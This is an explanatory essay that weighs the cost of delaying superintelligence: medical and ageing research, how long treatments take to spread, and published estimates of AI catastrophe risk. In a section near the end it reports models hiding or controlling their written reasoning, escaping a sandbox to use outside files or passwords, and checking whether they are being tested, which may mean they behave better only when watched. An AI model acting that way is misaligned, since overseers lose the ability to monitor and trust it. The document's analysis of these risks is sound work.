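The two camps disagree less than this suggests. TIME reports that Olshansky also thinks further large gains would need treatments aimed at ageing itself. So both camps expect nearly everyone to die of old age under present medicine, however well governments distribute it. They differ over what biology might achieve. Progress has been slow. According to *Open problems in ageing science*, researchers showed in 1935 that underfed rats live longer, and the mechanisms of ageing are still in dispute. But de Grey (2004) argues in *Escape Velocity* that a modest first success could lead to advances far beyond what people expect.

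### Harder ideas and fewer researchers

Some economists think that progress is slowing well beyond medicine. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. They found that keeping up the steady doubling in the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, a country has to double its researchers every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

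That will be hard if there are fewer people. The United Nations puts the world's fertility at 2.25 births per woman, one fewer than a generation ago. It expects the rate to fall to 2.1, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself, by the late 2040s. In 63 countries and areas, home to 28% of humanity, the population has already peaked. The UN puts the probability that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has argued that if populations keep shrinking, the flow of new ideas could end and living standards would stop rising.

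Bloom's result depends partly on measuring growth in percentages. If researchers raise output from 100 to 102 in one year, it grows by 2%. If the same number of researchers later raise it from 200 to 202 in a year, they add just as much, but output grows by only 1%, so their measured productivity halves. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity tends to rise by fairly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Such progress looks slow when measured as a growth rate, but it continues to make people better off.

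The number of researchers also depends on much more than population. Many talented people in poor countries never get the training or laboratories they need, and narrow AI can take over some of the work. Populations also decline slowly. The United Nations expects the number of women of childbearing age to keep growing until the late 2050s, so shrinking populations hardly matter for a delay of five or ten years. They are a better argument against giving up superintelligence permanently.

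### Catastrophes from other sources

While people wait, they also remain exposed to wars, pandemics and other disasters that superintelligence might help prevent. In 2021, the worst year of the Covid-19 pandemic, deaths exceeded the expected number by 10.4 million, or 17.9%, according to the WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). The pandemic therefore killed about 0.13% of humanity that year, on top of the 0.75% who die in a normal year.

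Existential risk is harder to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk occurs once, during a transition such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay gives researchers time to lower the step risk from AI, but state risks accumulate in the meantime and other dangerous technologies may arrive.

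McAleese takes most of the figures from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. The figure for nuclear war is so low because it covers only wars from which humanity would never recover. Someone who cares about people alive today should also count a war that killed a billion of them, even if civilisation could rebuild.

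McAleese guesses that launching AI in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. State risks add only about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less. If they were the only other danger, the world could wait a thousand years. But Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and other new technologies together carry a risk of about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, about a twelfth of McAleese's guess for the reduction from a year of safety research. Most of the risk could instead fall within a few decades of rapid advances in biotechnology.

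McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. But the size of the AI risk isn't enough to decide this, because waiting a year lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases other risks. If AI carried a 90% risk that no research could reduce, that would be a strong reason never to launch, but no reason to launch in five years instead of now. A 5% risk that one year of work would halve is well worth a year's wait. A large AI risk favours delay because it usually leaves more risk for safety research to remove. All of these numbers are guesses, and McAleese calls the ones about AI very uncertain.

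One reply is to build superintelligence quickly, so that an aligned one can help by the time engineered pandemics become easy to make. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time for safety research, and prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of AGI might help people make new bioweapons or set off a major war, so waiting at that stage could be more dangerous than waiting now.

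For people now alive, these risks add fairly little to the harm of waiting. Even a risk of 0.08% a year is only about a tenth of ordinary mortality. These risks matter much more on the impersonal view.

### The cost of one year's delay

Most of the 62 million people who die during a year's delay would have died even if the launch had gone ahead on time. New medicines have to pass clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world, as Bostrom says of treatments from near-AGI systems. The delay would cause all 62 million deaths only if cures would otherwise have arrived on launch day and spread at once.

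Suppose instead that a successful launch produces treatments for everything people now die of, that coverage rises steadily from no one to everyone over fifteen years, and that 62 million people a year would die without the treatments. During the first year, coverage rises from zero to one-fifteenth, averaging one-thirtieth, so the treatments save about 2 million people and the other 60 million die. If the launch comes a year late, about 2 million more people will have died by the end of that first year.

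More deaths follow, however, because the rest of the rollout is also a year late. In each of the next 14 years, the treatments cover one-fifteenth less of the population than they would have, so about 4.1 million more people die each year. Another 2 million die in the sixteenth year, before coverage is complete. The total is 62 million, which on these assumptions matches the result of the simple multiplication, although that method is wrong about who dies and when. Slow distribution by itself therefore postpones the deaths caused by delay but doesn't reduce their number.

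Waiting a year does less harm if governments use the extra time to build factories and train staff, so that treatments start a year late but still reach everyone by the original date. That would halve the total harm.

| If successful treatments would have... | Lives lost during the year of delay | Lives lost in total |
|---|---|---|
| reached everyone on launch day | 62 million | 62 million |
| spread over 15 years, and delay moves every stage back a year | 2 million | 62 million |
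| taken 10 years to develop, then spread over 15, with every stage a year later | none | 62 million |
| spread over 15 years, and still reach everyone by the original date | 2 million | 31 million |

These totals assume that the launch succeeds and that nothing else would have saved the same people. If the launch has an 80% chance of success, the expected loss from delay falls by a fifth, from 62 million to about 50 million. It falls further if ordinary medicine would have found some of the cures anyway.

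How long treatments take to arrive also affects who has reason to hurry. If they take ten years to develop, a 90-year-old with three years to live will die before they exist, whether the launch happens today or next year. Most of the people who would die because of a year's delay are those who, without the treatments, would die between ten and twenty-six years from now. Many of them are in their sixties and seventies today.

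## Estimate what a superintelligence would add to slower means

The benefit of superintelligence is the difference between what it would deliver and what people would get without it. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and ordinary research would cure it in 50 years but a superintelligence would cure it in five. If the cure reaches everyone at once, the disease kills 50 million people without superintelligence and 5 million with it, so superintelligence saves 45 million. But if better tools let ordinary researchers work twice as fast, they find the cure in 25 years, and superintelligence saves only 20 million. Estimating the benefit therefore requires a forecast of progress by slower means as well as one for superintelligence.

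### Amodei's forecast

The best-known estimate of the fast route is Dario Amodei's, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, guesses that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. By powerful AI he means roughly "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is at least AGI but might fall short of superintelligence. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the cures Amodei has in mind as prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and an end to most cancers. Amodei also hopes that today's children can live as long as they want.

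Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay mainly calling for slower AI development, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. This is an earlier date than he gave in 2024, because he now counts the five to ten years from September 2026 rather than from the arrival of powerful AI.

Amodei bases the forecast on his view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier, since biologists had known of CRISPR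 for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. Small, poorly funded projects often produced them. Most do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. He stops at tenfold because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them, and he is very sceptical that anyone could get a century of progress in one year.

These are reasonable arguments, but they draw on famous successes, where cleverness was most likely to matter. CRISPR also became easier to notice during those 25 years as DNA sequencing got cheaper. And faster discoveries may not speed up the rest of biology. If discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half keeps its present pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years instead of five. That would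 still be extraordinary, so the forecast does not need every detail to be right, but it does depend on the discoveries becoming treatments quickly.

### Trials and biological time

A new drug takes 12 to 15 years on average to develop, according to *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), a report from the medical charity Wellcome. Amodei attributes part of the delay in clinical trials to bureaucracy but most of it to the drugs' small effects. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a huge study to distinguish its effect from chance. A drug that worked much better would need a smaller and shorter trial.

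A simple calculation supports this. Suppose half the people in a trial get a drug, and let *h* be their death rate divided by that of the other half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, researchers have to wait for about 31.4/(ln *h*)² deaths. The table shows how long that takes in a trial of 10,000 people aged about 70 if 2% of the untreated people die each year.

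| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,800 | 15 years |
| 20% | about 630 | 3.5 years |
| 50% | about 65 | 5 months |

A trial could thus show within half a year that a drug halves the death rate. But a five-month trial shows only that the drug helps for five months, and it can't detect harm that appears after a decade. A treatment meant to keep 30-year-olds young would hardly change their death rate for a long time, because so few of them die. David Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster to show researchers sooner whether a drug worked.

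One way round this is to measure something that changes early and predicts the later outcome, such as a protein in the blood. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at the drug company Merck, warns that researchers first have to show that the early signal predicts the later one, which means waiting for both. This work needs money more than intelligence. A company that pays for it also helps its competitors, so Shaywitz suggests that charities and governments may have to fund it.

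Trials delay the first cures more than they limit the eventual number. If every treatment needs seven years of testing, nothing designed after the launch reaches patients for seven years, but hundreds of treatments might arrive together in the eighth. Amodei expects some unavoidable delay, but also a great deal of work in parallel. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through testing and approval in about a year, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months. Covid was a favourable case, though, because so many people were catching the disease that a vaccine could show its effect within weeks. Hundreds of simultaneous trials would also need patients, doctors and clinics. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who fears that AI will speed up the paperwork but do little to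 change the slow work of recruiting and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites.

All of this assumes that a superintelligence could find drugs that work very well. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, doubts that present knowledge is enough. According to Shaywitz, she thinks people who imagine AI finding cures in existing data assume that biologists already understand the human body well enough. Biologists have measured only a small part of it, and animals are often a poor guide to people for the diseases that have resisted treatment longest, such as dementia. Drug companies meanwhile concentrate on what they do understand. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets (a target is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on).

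Amodei answers that people picture the wrong kind of AI. He has in mind a virtual biologist that decides which experiments to run, directs robots or people to run them and invents better instruments, not a program that only analyses data and is stuck with bad data. Koller and Amodei therefore agree that someone has to do the measuring, but they differ over how much is needed and how far intelligence can speed it up. Nielsen (2024) takes a middle position in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, arguing that robots could collect data on a much larger scale and superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks, but new ones would take their place.

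### Factories and clinics

After a treatment is approved, somebody has to make it and get it to patients. A superintelligence could design a medicine that is easier to produce, and it could plan factories and supply routes better than people do. It would still have to wait for builders, machinery and raw materials, at least until robots did most of that work. A year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and better science alone would not have changed that.

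Amodei is fairly optimistic about delivery because new medicines, unlike many inventions, usually come into wide use. This is true in countries with working health systems. Elsewhere, as UNICEF's figures on child deaths show, governments have often failed for decades to deliver medicines that cost very little. Some inventions could work despite weak institutions. For example, a single-dose vaccine that needs no refrigeration can reach a village without a clinic. Drug companies have had little reason to look for such inventions, since Wellcome finds that markets steer research towards cancer and immune disorders and away from infections whose sufferers cannot pay high prices. AI that made research very cheap would weaken that bias.

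### Poverty when the remedy is known

The same reasoning applies with more force to poverty and hunger. The 811 million people in extreme poverty consume an average of $1.95 a day, $1.05 below the World Bank's line. Closing that gap would take about $310 billion a year if every dollar reached the right person. That is roughly half of one per cent of the $66 trillion that the world's 8.2 billion people consume each year, at an average of $22 a day. Real programmes would cost more, because some money is lost along the way and poor people are hard to find, but the world is plainly rich enough already to close the gap.

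Making the world richer would therefore not by itself end extreme poverty. If superintelligence quadrupled world consumption, closing the gap would take about an eighth of one per cent of it. Aid would be easier to afford, and some of the growth would probably reach poor countries without aid, as it did in China. But most of the countries making too little progress suffer from war, bad economic management or corruption, and an army could still block food convoys in a richer world.

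Amodei is less confident about economic development than about medicine. He gives average income per person as about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says that people constrain economies in many ways. He still expects AI to help, because some countries have gone from poor to rich and intelligence seems to help in making the decisions that got them there. He is more doubtful about war. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will promote peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

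Better advice helps only if a government wants to end poverty. If it doesn't, a superintelligence would have to persuade, bypass or overrule its leaders. An AI that could overrule governments would have taken political power from humans, which most people who hope for superintelligence do not want. Amodei himself says that governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI. The claim that superintelligence would end poverty is therefore too strong unless it comes with an explanation of who would use the superintelligence and why they would use it to help the poor. The weaker claim that it would make poverty much easier to end is plausible.

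Superintelligence could add the most where nobody knows what to do. People already know most of what it would take to give everyone the health of a rich country. But the diseases of ageing take far more years of life, and no government could end them today, however much it spent.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

The best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. Cancers found between screenings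 numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds, from other reports on the same trial, that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The researchers did not measure whether fewer women died or how many of the cancers found would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors who could consult the model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic problems, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Accurate AI does not automatically make medicine more accurate, because people have to learn when to trust it.

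Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much larger gain in diagnosis. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the answer. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, while general doctors working alone with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, had criticised an earlier version of the study for denying doctors textbooks and the help of colleagues. The new version still excluded colleagues. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on the study, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and none took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex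 Case Benchmark* (2026) explains that the tests did not establish whether patients would do better, because they took place in a simulation. A hospital study is planned.

Drugs are a more direct test of Amodei's forecast, and here AI has achieved less. IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology firm, reports that as of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that in a late-stage trial it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, against 13.9% for an existing pill, deucravacitinib. Two other trials, with 1,801 patients in total, compared it with a placebo and an older drug, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope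 in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. It is unclear how much credit AI deserves. The company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

AI played a larger part in rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. IntuitionLabs reports that in an early trial of whether the drug works, the amount of air treated patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks, while it fell by 20.3 millilitres in patients on a placebo. That is a short trial for a disease that usually takes years to kill. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its final-stage trial in September 2026.

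Results for groups of drugs suggest that AI helps more with safety than with effectiveness. Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials give a first indication of whether it works. *AI drug pipeline tracker* puts the usual success rates at about 70% for Phase I and 33% for Phase II. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that drugs from AI companies passed Phase I 80% to 90% of the time but passed Phase II only about 40% of the time, which is close to the industry's normal rate and based on few drugs. Raising the Phase I rate from 70% to 85% would yield only about a fifth more drugs, and raising it to 100% would yield 43% more, whereas raising the Phase II rate to 100% would triple the number.

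A review that Shaywitz co-wrote likewise concludes that improving Phase II matters most and calls the clinical impact of AI so far "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski report that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II. These disappointing results are weak evidence about superintelligence, because a drug takes years to reach Phase II and so they mostly reflect AI from several years ago, which was far less capable than today's. They do show that being good at designing molecules is not enough.

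### Research on ageing

The slower means also have to cure diseases that nobody yet knows how to cure. Yudkowsky argues that sick and dying people probably have a better chance of survival with some combination of biomedical research, narrow AI and brain preservation than with a rush to superintelligence. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, this could be true even if the slower means did not work very well, but they would have to work much better if a launch would probably succeed.

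Research on ageing is the most ambitious ordinary research, because a treatment that slowed ageing would delay heart disease, cancer and dementia together. Some drugs do this in animals. In 2009 three American laboratories gave rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to 600-day-old mice, roughly equivalent in age to 60-year-old people. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. If the same proportions held in people, which nobody has shown, the gain would be around a decade. That is several times what most medical advances achieve, but far less than the centuries Bostrom imagines.

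Progress in this work depends on money and time as well as intelligence. The physician Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed a six-year trial to find out whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. They spent years looking for money to run it, largely because the patent on metformin has expired and no company stands to profit. A government that wanted the benefits of superintelligence without the risk could begin by paying for trials like this one. A trial proposed by a superintelligence would take just as long, unless it tested a much stronger drug.

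### Tools without agents

Narrow AI could speed up the slower means, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a way to separate it from dangerous AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these and forbid those that combine all three. His rule would allow AlphaFold, which is far better than any person at predicting the shapes of proteins but cannot do anything else and does not act by itself.

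Such tools may be too weak. Shaywitz observes that AI does well when data are plentiful and feedback is fast and reliable, and that protein folding offered both after decades of laboratory work. Researchers deciding which process to target in Alzheimer's disease have neither. Amodei expects the acceleration he predicts to come from AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including planning and directing research. That AI would be intelligent, general and autonomous, which is the combination Aguirre wants to forbid. If Amodei is right about the source of the acceleration, a world limited to tools will get much less of it.

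Tools may also not stay narrow. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that can act and choose its own data will usually outperform one that only answers questions, so users have a reason to turn tools into agents. Microsoft's diagnostic system fits this pattern. Sizov reports that much of its improvement came from better underlying models, and that it did best with OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So a hospital that wants the best diagnosis has a reason to want better general AI.

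But those general models already exist, and delaying superintelligence would not require hospitals to give them up. The Swedish trial and the GPT-4 experiment suggest that doctors have hardly begun to use what is available. A delay would forgo only the benefit that stronger systems would bring beyond what people can still get from present ones, and nobody knows how large that extra benefit is.

Keeping AI narrow may prevent it from taking over, but people can still misuse it. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reversed the setting that made their software avoid toxic molecules. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX.

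So far there is no good evidence that AI tools have made new cures arrive sooner, let alone twice as fast. If they never do, the advantage of superintelligence in the opening example stays near 45 million lives, provided it can find the cure in five years.

### Brain preservation

Yudkowsky argues for brain preservation on the grounds that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely also restore a person from a well-preserved brain.

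There is reasonable evidence that preservation can keep the brain's structure. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method that pumps a chemical fixative through the brain and cools it to about −135°C without forming ice. Electron microscope images of a rabbit's brain, and later a pig's, showed that the connections between cells had survived, and the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that promotes such research, awarded prizes for both. But the fixative kills the tissue. To revive someone, future doctors would have to repair the brain molecule by molecule or reproduce it in a computer, and philosophers disagree about whether a reproduction would be the same person.

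Neuroscientists are divided on whether a brain's structure is enough to recreate a mind. In a 2025 study, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which brain cells are connected and how strongly. Their estimates of the chance that someone could in principle recreate a working mind from a preserved brain varied widely and centred on about 40%.

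That is only one of the steps needed for revival. Suppose someone accepts the 40%, and gives a 50% chance that their brain is preserved well and promptly and a 50% chance that an organisation looks after it until somebody can and will revive them. Their overall chance is then 10%. That is much better than their odds with a superintelligence that is nearly certain to kill everyone, which is the comparison Yudkowsky makes, but much worse than their odds with a launch that will probably go well, if the cures arrive in time.

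Even if a superintelligence were launched perfectly tomorrow, many of the oldest people would die before the cures arrived, so preservation could matter to them whether or not the world waits. But preservation can hardly replace cures on a large scale now. Organisations have preserved only a few hundred people, and many people die suddenly or far from any team that could preserve them. Dementia may also destroy part of what preservation is meant to save.

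## Estimate the risk and how much waiting lowers it

Deciding when to launch a superintelligence requires estimates of the probability of catastrophe if it launched now and the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which a year of safety research lowers that probability. If the risk is 20% and a year of research would cut it to 10%, the rate is 50%. Nobody has measured either number, but McAleese guesses that the risk is 50% and would fall by one percentage point a year, which implies a rate of only 2%.

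### Estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the risk run from less than 1% to near certainty. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares the estimates of three researchers who work or used to work at leading AI companies: Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, Marcus Williams of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving says that his figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many basic debates remain unresolved. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the views of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. The figure in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is for an AI takeover, which some people might survive.

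The table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and a panel of AI experts questioned in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Who and when | Estimate | Outcome | Period and conditions |
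|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 75% | AI takes over irreversibly | During 18 months of development at full speed |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | No date given |
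| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years |
| Median expert, 2026 | 10% | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid |
| Median expert, 2026 | 2% | The same | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given |
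| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the comparison with Russian roulette, has put the probability of doom as high as 99.99%. Yann LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic among AI researchers, thinks any number is a wild guess but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios.

### Why the estimates disagree

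People who estimate the risk are partly answering different questions. If half of all AI takeovers killed everyone, a 75% chance of takeover would mean a 37.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Amodei's figure is vaguer. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and that could happen without everyone dying.

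Most of the figures also don't assume a launch now. A researcher who answers 5% may think there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, perhaps after decades of safety work. The same researcher might consider a launch next year far more dangerous. The survey median is therefore probably lower than the risk of launching now, at least for people who think safety research works. The expert panel's 10% could be too high, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much easier to cause than extinction.

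The estimate also depends on who answers. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that few people quit partway through, and that the median would still be 5% if everyone who quit had been among the least worried. This doesn't account for people like Dietterich who never started the survey. The audience at a public debate at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question.

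The researchers' answers also varied widely around the median. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Other surveys have asked about attitudes. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that on the whole they are not. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. These results are compatible, since someone can think extinction unlikely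 and still want to slow down. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, but their answers add little because models learn mostly from what people have written.

Even people who answer exactly the same question disagree, because a catastrophe depends on whether a superintelligence pursues aims that conflict with human survival, whether its developers fail to notice or launch it anyway, whether it can overpower everyone, and whether smaller accidents come too late to prompt better precautions. Someone who gives each of these a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 66% risk, while someone who gives each 50% gets 6%. Moderate disagreements at each step produce a tenfold difference in the result. Breaking the problem into steps can also make the risk look too small, since it is easy to leave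 out other routes to the same disaster.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has recently changed his thinking about the first of these steps. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls telling Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks most of his arguments from that time have well-known replies. The usual reply to this one is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but still defeats its human opponents. Gowers has not settled on a probability and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. Forecasters also disagree about the later steps. Some of the 2026 panel expect early disasters to force governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

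Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hinton agrees that such numbers are gut feelings. The lack of data is a good reason not to care much whether an estimate is 10% or 20%. But it counts against confident low estimates as much as confident high ones, and anyone who wants to launch now needs some reason to think the risk is low.

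### Evidence that could change the estimates

The most useful evidence would show whether methods of controlling AI keep working as AI gets stronger. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, and in December it reported that they were. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so.

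AI models' behaviour in tests has improved. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But the AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test 96% of the time, so some of the improvement may come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

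Together, these findings give little reason to change a high or a low estimate of the risk much. There would be strong reason to lower an estimate if a method reliably exposed hidden aims in one generation of models and, without redesign, in the next. A model that pursued a concealed plan for weeks outside any test would be a strong reason to raise it.

### Amodei's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he believes developers can make the risk very small with the right choices.

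Amodei is right that no single catastrophe probability applies to every way of building superintelligence. Williams's 70% explicitly assumes that nobody regulates or slows the work. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk falls from 75% to around 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. But anyone deciding whether to allow a launch has to consider the risk from companies as they will probably behave under commercial pressure, which may be much higher than the risk from an ideally careful company. Amodei also runs one of these companies, so he has an interest in believing that careful companies can manage the danger. He opposes a pause but wants development to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely. How much slowing down helps depends on what researchers can learn in the extra time.

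### A model of what time buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A catastrophe means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, whether or not everyone dies.

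Gan applies the distinction between state risks and step risks to AI itself. *State hazard* is the danger per month of running a model of a given strength. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

A company that develops AI at half the speed spends twice as many months at each level of capability. That doubles the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Slowing down would therefore raise the risk if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% lengthens the period from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research is useless, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

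Useful safety research changes this, because knowledge accumulates. Gan treats it as a stock, *S*, that reduces both kinds of danger:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

Each time *S* grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard halves, and what researchers learn now also protects people from every later model. If the monthly hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Halving the hazard lowers *H* to 0.69 and the chance to 50%. Readers can use the same formula to work out how much safety research different starting points would require.

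| Chance of catastrophe at first | After one halving of the hazard | Halvings needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 8.8 |
| 75% | 50% | 7.1 |
| 50% | 29% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.4 |

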